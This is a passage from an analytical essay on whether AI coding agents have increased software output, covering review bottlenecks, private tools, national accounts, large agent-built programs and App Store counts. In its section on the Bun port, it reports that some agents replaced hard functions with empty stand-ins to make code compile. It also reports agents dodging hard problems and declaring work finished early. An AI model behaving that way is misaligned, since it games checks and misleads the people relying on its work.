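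Even where review is the limit, the cause may be the AI. In the model, a person can check a certain amount of AI output per unit of effort, $\phi$, and effective output is the smaller of what the AI produces and what the person can check. Better AI work needs less checking, so $\phi$ rises with quality, and when $\phi$ is unlimited the AI needs no reviewer. Slow review therefore partly reflects how far people can trust the code, and an AI whose code always needs careful reading is a limited programmer even if it writes fast. Demirer made a related point to Eastwood in *AI boosts worker productivity*, describing some bottlenecks as technical and mechanical tasks that people must do because AI isn't good at them. Other delays, such as a fixed release calendar or a manager who must sign off, have nothing to do with AI ability.

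People disagree about how long human bottlenecks will last. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can already do everything teams want from a reviewer, at lower cost, and that keeping mandatory human review just creates the next queue. If so, the limit is largely habit and could lift quickly once teams change their rules. Jones expects the big economic gains only once people have automated the vast majority of weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of that framework but expects the automation to come far sooner. Demirer and colleagues' estimates can't settle this, because they stop in early February 2026 and the researchers assumed that no AI tool worked on the release stage.

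Human bottlenecks explain a shortage of finished products better than they explain a shortage of large AI-built systems. A company with customers has good reasons to make people check every change. But someone who only wants to test whether agents can build a database or a compiler can skip human review, so if agents kept failing at this, it would be hard to blame human bottlenecks.

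## The case that the new software is recent, private or not yet visible

On this third view, AI already makes software much cheaper to build, and Judge is wrong to assume that more software must mean sharply higher public counts. Its supporters argue that public counts can miss this software because useful agents are very recent, people and companies keep much of what they build to themselves, and much of the work goes into existing products, where users don't notice it.

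### How recent the useful agents are

Searls dated useful AI coding to the spring of 2025, but others put it later. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, said in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) that coding agents went from "often-work" to "mostly-work" in November 2025, so that a developer could use one every day without spending most of the time fixing its mistakes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in a post that Willison quoted in February 2026 that agents "basically didn't work before December".

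These are the impressions of two enthusiasts, but measurements also show a speed-up. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) fitted a trend to the METR time horizons of leading models from 2023 and 2024 and compared it with eight later models. All eight beat the trend, and the median horizon was 3.6 times as long as predicted. Demirer and colleagues found that Claude Code's effect on commits also rose after a new model came out in late November 2025.

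If Willison's date is right, a chart that ends in 2025 can show almost nothing about agents that mostly work. It is less clear how long new software should take to appear after that date. Santo suggested that developers are bad at shipping what they make and had only just started. But OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant, had its first commit on 24 November 2025 and was famous by February. By contrast, Willison called one of his own holiday projects, a version of JavaScript written in Python, buggy, slow and insecure, and he has since quietly retired quite a few of the others.

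The delay before new software shows up in the statistics is a decent explanation for the flat charts of 2025, but it gets weaker every month. It already matters less for small programs, because the number of new packages on several registries has been growing faster since 2025. Delay could still apply to large products that take years to mature.

### Software for one person

Many of the programs people now make are intended only for their makers. In *Software for One*, Meiklejohn (2026) compares them to the little BASIC programs that his parents, who didn't work in computing, wrote on a Commodore 64 to automate parts of their jobs. Those programs didn't need a market or other users. Schmidt (2026) uses the term "audience-of-one apps" for tools he built because AI had made building them easier to justify than using other people's open-source tools.

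AI may lead some developers to keep changes private that they would once have contributed to public projects. Saffron (2025), in *The age of personalized software*, describes altering existing programs for personal use and keeping the result in a private fork (a separate copy of the project). The AI-written changes can be too messy to contribute back, and Saffron doesn't want to make anyone review them.

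All three writers are experienced programmers, so their habits reveal little about everyone else's. In January 2026, Willison quoted a passage about an imagined friend who is told they can now create any app instantly. The friend says that sounds cool, goes off to think of an idea, and never builds anything, because most people's problems are not "software-shaped" and most people wouldn't notice if they were. If that is typical, much of the missing personal software was never built, because demand for it is weak.

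### Tools that companies build instead of buying

Private software could matter more inside companies, which spend a lot on programs and sometimes need only a few of their features. Malo and colleagues compare the two choices over $T$ months. A company should build its own tool when

$$B+V+M+\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_t+m_t)+\lambda F+\Delta \;<\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t+I+A+S$$

The left side includes the costs of writing the tool ($B$), checking it ($V$) and moving over to it ($M$), monthly hosting ($h_t$) and maintenance ($m_t$), and the expected cost of failures ($\lambda F$). The right side includes the vendor's monthly price ($p_t$) and the costs of integration ($I$), administration ($A$) and being locked in to the vendor ($S$). $\Delta$ covers things that are hard to price, such as convenience and trust, and can favour either side.

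Suppose ten people each pay $15 a month for a screen recorder, which comes to $5,400 over three years. A developer who charges $100 an hour could build a replacement with 80 hours of writing, 20 hours of checking and one hour of maintenance a month, for a three-year total of $13,600. If an agent did all the writing for free, the replacement would still cost $5,600, slightly more than the subscription. If the agent also halved the maintenance, it would cost $3,800, and building would be cheaper. A company's decision can therefore depend on the cost of checking and maintenance even when the code is free.

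In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026, 32 percent said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build what it needed itself (Malo and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). This is the most direct evidence that private tools are displacing purchases, but it doesn't show how much they are displacing. A company that skipped one cheap add-on counts the same as one that dropped a major system, and McKinsey didn't measure the spending involved or check whether the replacements worked.

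Most in-house tools also don't seem to replace paid software. Among 13,338 people in Stack Overflow's 2026 developer survey who described what they build in-house, 77.3 percent make small scripts and 63.0 percent make internal tools for their team, but only 18.6 percent said they were replacing paid vendors. A company can therefore build a lot of private software without cancelling a subscription, and that software would not appear in sales figures.

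Evidence from software buyers mostly shows little change. Futurum Group's *Enterprises Maintain 56% Build-In-House Preference Despite SaaS Strengths* (2026) reports a survey of 830 IT decision-makers, of whom 56.0 percent preferred to build most applications in-house, compared with 56.6 percent in late 2025. These are stated preferences, but they barely changed in the months when agents had supposedly become good enough to rely on.

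Malo and colleagues also looked at installs through Homebrew, a tool for installing programs on Macs. Yearly installs of Postman, which developers use to test connections between programs, rose from 63,350 in 2019 to 139,258 in 2026, and those of the note-taking app Notion rose from 6,140 to 60,782. Bruno, an open-source rival to Postman, has reached 54 percent of Postman's installs, but it dates from before ChatGPT. Employment at US software publishers was 652,900 in August 2026, slightly below its peak of 664,300 in November 2022. Vendors don't appear to be losing many customers, though Homebrew installs aren't paid seats and Homebrew users aren't typical buyers.

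### What the national accounts can miss

US investment figures are the broadest evidence against a switch from buying software to building it. According to Malo and colleagues, in-house software, which firms write for their own use, made up 13.3 percent of software investment in 2025, down from 14.0 percent in 2022. The share of packaged software rose from 46.3 to 49.6 percent, mostly displacing custom software, which firms commission from outside and which fell from 39.7 to 37.1 percent.

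The in-house figure is not a count of tools. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) can't observe a price for software that nobody sells, so it adds up what the software cost to make. According to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), statisticians multiply the number of programmers and systems analysts in selected industries by their wages, then halve the result on the assumption that these employees spend about half their time on new or improved in-house software. Roughly,

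$$\text{in-house investment}\approx k\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times N\times w$$

where $N$ is the number of programmers and analysts, $w$ is their average wage, and $k$ scales wages up to cover benefits, equipment and other costs.

If a company has ten programmers earning $150,000 each, their wages contribute $750,000 to measured investment. That amount stays the same if agents let them make three times as many tools. If the company lets two of them go and the other eight make as many tools as all ten did, measured investment falls by 20 percent. An accountant who builds a tool with an agent adds nothing, because accountants aren't in $N$. Adjusting for inflation doesn't help much, since BEA's price index for this software is also based partly on programmers' wages.

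BEA still estimates in-house software by summing costs, starting with labour, according to Santiago Calderón (2026) in *Toward Economics Statistics On*. Its quarterly estimates depend on employment data, according to BEA's *NIPA Handbook*. Coyle and Poquiz (2025) expect the same difficulty more widely, writing that it will be "challenging to see signs of transformation in current statistics".

A company that switches to building its own software might even raise the packaged share of software spending. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that suppliers often provide AI as packaged or custom software, so some of the rise in the packaged share may be spending on AI, including the agents that companies use to write their own tools.

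The national accounts could easily miss thousands of extra private tools, but they would be less likely to miss companies cancelling subscriptions in large numbers. BEA estimates purchased software from sellers' receipts, so mass cancellations should lower the estimate unless spending on AI offset the lost revenue. The annual series ends in 2025, only weeks after the improvement that Willison describes, so it can't yet show how companies responded.

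### Changes inside existing products

AI-written code can also go into products that people already use. In March 2026, Willison reported that work with a coding agent had made Liquid, the software Shopify uses to turn store templates into web pages, 53 percent faster at that job, with 61 percent fewer requests for memory. Shoppers might notice pages loading slightly sooner, or no change. Like the PDF export in the note-taking app, this improvement doesn't add to counts of new software.

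The changes that made the template engine Liquid faster are visible in its commit history because it is open source, and the same improvement in a private product would show up in the company's own records. If much of the missing output is going into improvements like this one, commits should rise much faster than new products. Demirer and colleagues did find that pattern among people who adopted AI tools, but human bottlenecks and low-value code would produce it too. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to measure whether many established products, not just Liquid, are improving faster than they used to, for example in speed or in the number of bugs fixed.

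BEA's figure for in-house software wouldn't settle the question either, because it leaves out work on programs that a company sells. BEA counts that work as research and development.

### Could anything count against this view?

These arguments could be used to explain away any absence of new software. If public counts are flat, a defender can say the software is private. If companies still buy as much software as ever, the defender can say the private tools add to those purchases rather than replace them. If investment in in-house software falls, the reply is that BEA is measuring wages. Even a shortage of private tools can be explained, since people may ask a chatbot to do the job and never need a program. Malo and colleagues found no new open-source rivals to the paraphrasing tool QuillBot that passed their screening, and suggest that general AI assistants may do some of its work. Marcus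 argues that a large increase in software would leave traces, and an increase that nobody could ever detect is hard to distinguish from no increase.

In a reply to Santo, the blogger Waylon Walker bet that people were building far more for every project they showed in public, but admitted to having no idea how anyone would measure the ratio.

Private building can plausibly hide a doubling or so of software output, but probably not a tenfold rise. Suppose total software grows by a factor of $g$ and the public count grows by a factor of $v$. The fraction of software that people publish must then have changed by a factor of $v/g$. For a flat chart to hide a tenfold rise, that fraction must have fallen by 90 percent, at just the pace needed to cancel the growth, which would be an odd coincidence. A survey that asked people how many tools they had built and how many they had published would give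 an estimate of the fraction.

Malo and colleagues also break the argument that customers will replace vendors into five steps and state in advance what would count against each. The last column below compares those tests with their data from October 2026.

| Step | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do longer software tasks | Time horizons take longer to double | Doubling about every 129 days since 2023 |
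| People build more software | No change beyond the earlier trend | Faster growth in new packages since 2025 |
| Alternatives to commercial products grow faster than software in general | Their share of new projects stays flat | Repositories calling themselves an "open source alternative" rose from 3.3 to 11.9 per 100,000 |
| People use the alternatives | Use stays negligible | Bruno has 54 percent of Postman's installs, AppFlowy 2.4 percent of Notion's |
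| Buyers switch to building | Investment shares and commercial installs stay unchanged | In-house share down, commercial installs up |

By their own test, the last step is failing so far, though the McKinsey survey is the main evidence to the contrary. They also set later checks. By 2028, the share of in-house builders replacing vendors should be above 18.6 percent. By 2031, the vendors most exposed to home-made rivals should be under more pressure on prices, users or revenue than other vendors. If agents keep improving and paid replacement stays flat through these dates, they say, the strong form of their warning is wrong.

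Someone who believes that people are building extra private software, but not that it replaces other software, could be right even if the last step failed. They should still expect the second step to hold, because it would be strange if people built far more in private and no more in public. If public counts returned to their old trend while agents kept getting better, that would be evidence against the whole view.

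Privacy explains the absence of large systems much less well than the absence of small tools. A bank might well keep an AI-built payments system private, but AI companies and hobbyists whose agents write a working database or office suite have strong reasons to publicize it. For example, the Craft suite, which its makers publicized in October 2026, attempted to recreate Photoshop, Excel and ten other major programs.

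## Have AI agents built large software systems?

Neither slow reviewers nor private use explains a shortage of large AI-built systems very well, so it matters whether the shortage is real. During 2026, several companies published programs of 100,000 lines or more that agents had mostly written. Judging them fairly requires applying the same standard to each new example.

### What would count

Agents inflate line counts, so a better measure of a system's size is how long skilled people would have needed to build it, though someone has to estimate that. Three person-years (one person working for three years) seems a fair minimum for a large system, with 100,000 lines as a rough substitute when there is no estimate.

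A large program can be a port, which is a translation of an existing program into another programming language. Somebody has already decided what the program should do and how its parts fit together, so much of what Brooks called the essential difficulty is gone. Agents that port a program well have written and debugged a lot of code, but they have done little designing.

It also matters whether the agents started with a specification or a test suite (a set of automated checks). Human steering can mean a page of instructions at the start or an engineer correcting the agents every day. A program is in production when people rely on it for real work. Upkeep means developers can keep fixing and extending the program for a year or more, which is when badly organized code usually becomes expensive.

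A build can count against the strong version of the missing-software argument without doing well on all of these criteria. If AI couldn't complete a big project, no large program written mostly by agents should reach production, even a copy of an existing one. The other criteria help show how much of the developers' job the agents did.

### A compiler and a browser

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. According to Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks without internet access, which cost just under $20,000 in usage fees. The compiler can build a working version of Linux 6.9 for three processor families, as well as large programs such as the databases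 SQLite and Postgres. It passes 99 percent of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Each agent ran in a loop. It claimed a task by writing a small text file, did the work, merged its changes with those of the other agents and stopped. A new session then started in a clean environment. No agent was in charge. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' working environment.

This method stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A test suite gives agents hundreds of separate failures to divide among themselves, but building the kernel is one huge job, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. They were stuck until Carlini, a human expert, devised a new test using GCC, the standard free C compiler. It compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random remainder with the compiler the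 Claude agents had written. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the remainder, and the agents could narrow it down by switching some of those files back to GCC. That let them work on different bugs at the same time.

The compiler is not a replacement for GCC. It has to call GCC for one early step in starting Linux on PC processors, because its own code for that step is over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even when GCC's optimizations are all turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations, but new features and bug fixes often broke things that already worked. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes the work as almost free of human intervention, which is about right.

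Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026). Willison's takeaways from the review include that AI is automating a lot of rewriting and translation work, which makes design and stewardship more important.

Nobody had to approve the code, so the compiler's faults are fairly good evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do, though models were improving quickly. Opus 4.5, released about ten weeks earlier, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but could not write one that compiled any large real project.

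In January, Cursor tried a bigger project, building a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that hundreds of agents worked on it for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor had first let agents of equal rank claim tasks through a shared file with locks, but 20 of them got through about as much work as two or three. In a later version without locks, the agents avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes instead. Cursor then split the work between planners, which explored the code and created tasks, and workers, which each finished a task without considering the rest of the project.

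Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works". Goldman (2026) remarks in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that a half-working browser from a human team wouldn't have attracted attention.

The million-line total is a poor measure of how much the agents achieved. Later that month, Willison (2026) reported that one talented engineer with one agent had built a solid basic renderer, the part of a browser that draws pages, in three days. It had 20,000 lines of code, about a fiftieth of Cursor's total. He predicted that a small team with AI help would build a production-grade browser by 2029, so he evidently didn't think Cursor had already built one.

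### Why automatic tests help so much

Agents do far better on long projects when their work is easy to check automatically. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explains why in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering). An agent can write a test suite, see what fails, fix it and run the tests again until the budget runs out. It will sometimes get confused or make a bad decision, but a failing test usually exposes the mistake before it does lasting damage. Several agents can also write tests separately, so one agent's misunderstanding is less likely to spoil the whole project.

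A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a project has 1,000 pieces and an agent gets each piece wrong with probability $e$. The tests miss a fraction $m$ of the wrong pieces, and the agent redoes a piece until it passes. The share of finished pieces that are still wrong is

$$\frac{em}{1-e(1-m)}$$

The numerator is the chance that an attempt is wrong and passes anyway. The denominator is the chance that an attempt passes at all.

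With no tests, $m$ is 1, and an agent that gets a fifth of the pieces wrong leaves 200 faulty ones. If the tests miss only 1 percent of errors, the same agent leaves between two and three faulty pieces and needs an average of 1.25 attempts at each piece. An agent that gets only a tenth of the pieces wrong, but has tests that miss half of its errors, leaves about 53. In this example, good tests reduce the number of faulty pieces much more than a good agent does.

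The calculation assumes that repairing one piece never breaks another. That stopped being true near the end of the compiler project, when new features began to break old ones. Carlini added stricter automatic checks on every commit, but the problem didn't go away completely.

AI companies also benefit when work is easy to check, because they can train models on tasks that a machine can score. But Greenblatt thinks agents do much better when they can check the work themselves than when only the company can check it. This suggests that being able to correct mistakes as they work helps agents a great deal, beyond any benefit from training.

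Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the best publicly available models, with a good set-up, had a 50 percent time horizon of between a month and several years on easy-to-verify tasks that needed few new ideas. This was around 20 times as long as their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected it to be only about four times as long. He thought the horizon at a 90 percent success rate was much shorter.

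He also gave agents two easy-to-verify software projects that he thought would take people between 3 and 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue and how to measure progress. The agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program came close to beating a large closed-source program in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. In the other, their program was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source equivalent. By these estimates, the agents did between about 1 percent and a third of the work.

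The agents often treated the work as finished before attempting serious improvements. Greenblatt had to remind them to keep going and to clean up their code, which was still low quality. He has not named the projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates. Still, he measured partial progress on projects he had sized in advance, which is more informative than a demonstration published because it worked.

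The agents made much less progress on an AI research task that involved improving something already well optimized. They made between a few days' and just over a week's worth, mostly because they were bad at finding good ideas and choosing which to pursue. Even a reliable measure of progress doesn't help much when an agent doesn't know what to try next.

Greenblatt found agents especially good at replicating software, which means writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program. The original shows what the new program should do in almost any situation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and METR have a benchmark called MirrorCode for this kind of reimplementation. Greenblatt cited the two organisations' then-unpublished work on replication and thought better prompting and supporting software would improve the results further. Agents that do well on such a benchmark can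 write a lot of correct code, but the benchmark doesn't require them to decide what to build.

### Ports of working programs

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and it had crashes and memory leaks. Rust prevents many such errors automatically. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that porting its 535,496 lines by hand would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, with no time to fix or improve anything else. In May 2026, agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 ported it to Rust in 11 days, for about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

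Bun was unusually well suited to this because its developers had written its test suite in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux the suite contains 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner didn't skip or delete any tests.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate the patterns in Bun's Zig code into Rust. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude were working at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. At one stage the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among the agents. When the code first ran on Bun's test servers, 972 test files failed, and two days later 23 were failing.

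Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions. Agents working in the same folder disrupted each other's work until he banned the commands that caused it. When he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the difficult functions with empty stand-ins. Agents also wrote long comments to justify workarounds, so he told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. He had to understand Bun and recognize when the agents were cheating, but he didn't have to write Rust.

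The port introduced 19 known regressions, faults in things that had previously worked, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version users receive, so a feature worked in the developers' builds but failed for users. The new version also fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version and is 2 to 5 percent faster in Sumner's benchmarks.

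Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June. Willison searched his own installation and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which supports Sumner's account. Startup became 10 percent faster on Linux, and Sumner writes that otherwise hardly anyone noticed the change.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the project looking good. Andrew Kelley, one of his critics, has an interest too, because he created Zig, the language that Bun had just abandoned. Kelley's *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* describes Sumner as jumping into problems before he was equipped to solve them, with mediocre engineering as the result. If Bun's engineering was mediocre, the port will have kept many of its weaknesses, because Sumner told the agents to preserve the existing architecture. About 4 percent of the Rust code is also in sections marked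 "unsafe", where some of the language's protections don't apply.

GitHub used AI agents to port the Copilot runtime to Rust. The runtime manages Copilot agents' sessions, tools and calls to AI models. The port produced about 800,000 lines of code and took about 14.5 weeks and $120,000 in AI usage. Toub (2026), who led it, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. GitHub's publicity credited "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026) objects to this in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*. Toub's teammates also reviewed the work and wrote the code that connects the runtime to other programs.

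GitHub proceeded more cautiously than Bun. According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team replaced the old code in parts, over 128 pull requests, while still releasing new versions. The pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines of Rust each, too many for anyone to read closely, and Jovanović notes that no human read all 800,000 lines. People must therefore have relied heavily on tests to judge whether the code was right, as they did at Bun.

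Other companies are also using agents to rewrite their programs. Cursor had agents convert its own code from one interface framework to another over three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the automated tests, although Lin said it still needed careful review. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) reports that Microsoft moved the product's runtime from Python to Rust while the product was live. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, and contrasts them with well-known advice from 2000 that rewriting a program from scratch was the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. Shopify and Discord have announced their rewrites but not finished them.

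Large ports can still go wrong. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responds to a Microsoft job advert that set a target of one engineer, one month and one million lines of code. It calls the idea that a few engineers with AI could modernize a multi-million-line system in months "dangerously naive". By line count and time, Bun beat Microsoft's target, since one engineer merged a million-line change after 11 days. But Sumner had excellent tests and had designed the program himself. Bun's port is weak evidence about old systems at banks or government departments, which may have few tests and may have lost the people who understood them.

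### New programs from a description

The makers of the Craft suite began publishing their 12 open-source recreations of commercial products at the end of September 2026. The vendors don't publish the source code or internal tests for those products, so the builders had less to check their work against than Sumner did.

Malo and colleagues counted 11,760 commits and 2,633,601 lines of Rust in 12 days of public development. At least 61 percent of the commits name an AI as co-author. The project's instructions tell agents to work on their own and to ask a person only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords. But the suite is partly the work of people outside the project, 876 of whom opened pull requests and 2,075 of whom reported issues.

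According to the builders' own roadmaps, nine of the programs have reached the alpha stage and three haven't. By the same estimates, the median program is only half ready for real work. Journalists complained of missing features and heavy memory use. People have downloaded the release files over four million times, but that count includes automatic updates and doesn't show that anyone relies on the programs. There is no reason to expect the second half of the work to take only another 12 days, because agents can quickly add the features that are easy to copy, while the remaining ones may be rare, awkward or hard to test.

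The suite contains 30,928 test functions, but tests that agents write for a new program can be based on the same misunderstandings as the code. Malo and colleagues cite a case in which a physicist supervising a coding agent found an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. Bun's tests were more independent because they predated the Rust code and checked the behavior of a program that already worked.

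Benchmarks measure more systematically how well models build new programs, though only small ones. In Vibe Code Bench, from the company Vals AI, models build web applications from short written specifications, with a limit of five hours or 1,000 turns each. Each app then undergoes user interface tests and earns credit for a test if at least 90 percent of the steps succeed. In October 2026, nine recent models that Malo and colleagues selected scored between 86 and 92 percent.

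These scores are averages over tests, so they don't show how many apps worked completely. If every app faced 20 tests and had an independent 92 percent chance of passing each one, about 19 percent of the apps would pass all 20. If the failures were instead concentrated in apps that failed every test, 92 percent of the apps would pass all 20. The models also work in a prepared environment, and the tests don't cover security or whether the app keeps running for months. Malo and colleagues report that on another benchmark, SaaSBench, agents had difficulty configuring and connecting the many components of a business system.

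### How the builds compare

| | C compiler | Cursor's browser | Bun | Copilot runtime | Craft suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100,000 lines | Over 1 million lines | 535,000 lines ported | Over 800,000 lines | 2.6 million lines, 12 programs |
| New or copy | New code for a familiar kind of program | New code for a familiar kind of program | Port | Port | Recreations of commercial products |
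| Ready-made checks | Compiler test suites and GCC | Published web standards | 60,624 tests | Automated tests and the old version | The products' visible behaviour |
| Human steering | Tests and a way to split up the kernel | Set-up only, by Cursor's account | One engineer for most of 11 days | A lead engineer and reviewers | Makers and hundreds of outsiders |
| In production | No | No | Yes | Yes | Early versions only |
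| Upkeep | Fixes often broke other features | Not shown | Regressions fixed, under a year old | Under a year old | Days old when measured |
| Against the strong version? | Partly | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

Bun and the Copilot runtime show that AI agents can complete some large software projects. Agents wrote most of the code, both programs are well over 100,000 lines, and people use them in their daily work. Engineers steered both projects, but Bun's port took far less labour than the three person-years that Sumner thinks it would have taken by hand. AI usage cost about 31 cents per line of Zig at Bun and about 15 cents per line of Rust at GitHub. These figures exclude the engineers' pay, but they strongly suggest that large amounts of working code are no longer expensive to produce when good tests exist.

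No build in the table combines a new design with production use and a long record of maintenance. The compiler comes closest to a new design, but compilers have been around for decades and Carlini specified parts of the architecture himself. A clear example of agents building a large system would require them to turn a loosely described need into a large program, choose its structure, and keep it working for at least a year while its users asked for changes. The Bun and GitHub runtime projects did not require agents to do either of the first two.

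The lack of such an example is weaker evidence than it may appear. If coding agents became reliable only in November 2025, as Willison believes, even a system they finished that month would have had little more than a year of upkeep by now. If there were still no example at the end of 2027, that would be much harder to explain by timing.

Success stories are also subject to selection bias. Anthropic, Cursor and GitHub all sell coding tools and have little reason to publish their failures, so a manager planning a port can't tell from these builds how often such projects fail.

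A doubter can reasonably exclude ports, but doing so gives up the claim that AI can't handle large codebases. The doubter can still claim that agents are poor at design and at choosing what to try. Greenblatt's research task, where agents made days of progress rather than months, is more direct evidence for that claim than a shortage of finished products.

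## Has the amount of new software risen?

Bun and the Copilot runtime are evidence about large systems, but the volume version of the missing-software argument is about totals. It depends on premise 4, that public counts have not risen sharply. Judge's charts supported that premise, but much of their data ended in the spring of 2025. App stores, package registries and GitHub have all grown faster since then, though by very different amounts, and some of the growth has little to do with people making more software.

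### New apps on the App Store

Sensor Tower and Appfigures, two outside firms that track Apple's App Store, publish yearly counts of its new apps. According to The Information, Sensor Tower's count fell by 48 percent between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30 percent in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, the count was 235,800, up 84 percent from the same quarter of 2025.

Sensor Tower's latest figures run to the end of June 2026. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* (2026) puts the half-year total at almost 560,000 new apps, and Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, says the number doubled. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about 324,000 apps for April to June, up more than 110 percent from roughly 152,000 a year earlier, so growth was still speeding up.

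At this pace, the store will gain more than a million apps in 2026, passing the record of 890,000 in Sensor Tower's data. Developers set that record in 2016, without AI coding tools. The 2025 total was still about a third below it, so a year ago the chart showed only a partial recovery.

Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* gives lower numbers for recent years, with 557,000 new apps in 2025, up 24 percent from 448,000 in 2024. Its low point is 424,000 in 2023, whereas Sensor Tower's is about 420,000 in 2022. Appfigures' peak is over a million, in 2016.

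Most of the gap for 2025 may come from the calendar. Appfigures published its total on 5 December, with almost four weeks of the year left, and gave no cut-off date. If the figure covers only the 339 days up to then, the same pace over a full year gives

$$557{,}000\times\frac{365}{339}\approx 600{,}000$$

which is Sensor Tower's number. This can't explain why the two firms disagree about 2016. There the likelier reason is that outside trackers make different choices, for example about apps that disappear soon after launch. Even data from a single tracker can yield two growth rates. The Decoder reported growth of 24 percent for 2025 from a chart that drew on Sensor Tower's data, not 30, and growth of 60 percent for December alone.

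Apple's own figures can be used to check both firms' estimates. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 2,172,472 apps on the store. The year before, there were 1,961,596, up 4.89 percent, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. After removals, the store therefore gained about 211,000 apps in 2025, compared with about 91,000 in 2024. The difference, roughly 120,000, is between the increases in new apps found by Appfigures (109,000) and Sensor Tower (about 140,000), so the increase in new apps is real unless the number of removals changed a lot.

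The same reports suggest that developers are also updating existing apps more often. Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions in 2025, 1.33 million more than in 2024. New apps that reached the store account for about 140,000 of the increase. Rejections rose by about 160,000. Even if all of those additional rejections were new apps, the remaining increase of around a million must be mostly updates, which counts of new software don't include. Submissions grew by 17 percent in 2025, but they had already grown by 12.75 percent in 2024, and an update may be as small as a typo fix.

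### How far store rules and spam affect the app counts

Apple decides which apps get onto the App Store, so the number of new apps could change just because Apple became more or less strict. MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026) reports that Apple rejected over 1.2 million new apps in 2025, about twice as many as it approved, although it can reject the same app several times. If Apple had approved 40 percent of new-app submissions instead of a third, the number of new apps would have been a fifth higher.

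Apple rejected 23 percent of all submissions in 2025, down from 25 percent in 2024, which might explain a little of the 2025 growth. It can't plausibly explain the doubling in 2026, when Apple would have had to approve about two thirds of new apps. Developers have been complaining about slow reviews, which would hold the count down, but Apple denies the delay and says it approves 90 percent of apps within 48 hours.

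Apple also cited more than 371,000 submissions as spam in 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Apple says it blocked $2.2B in fraud on the App Store*. The totals exclude those apps but include the copycats that Apple missed. Copycats would be a flaw in the data for most purposes, but they are close to the Tetris clones that Judge asked for. Spam made by repackaging a template would still be poor evidence of AI coding ability.

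Appfigures suggests two further causes of the growth in 2025. Small developers had learned to get millions of downloads through TikTok, and subscriptions had made small apps profitable. Both might draw more people into making apps. But both began before 2025, and the count kept falling until 2023 despite them, so they explain a gradual rise better than a doubling within a year.

Launches on Google's store may have picked up later than on Apple's. Digital Today (2026) reports Appfigures data showing that launches on the two stores combined rose by 60 percent in the first quarter of 2026, while launches on Apple's alone rose by 80 percent. In April the figures were 104 and 89 percent. The combined rate must lie between the two stores' rates, so launches on Google Play must have grown by less than 60 percent in the first quarter and by more than 104 percent in April, though April is only one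 month of data. A third tracker, AppMagic, counted over 1.4 million new apps worldwide in 2025, up 25 percent, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *1.4 million apps launched in 2025, but only 10% broke through*.

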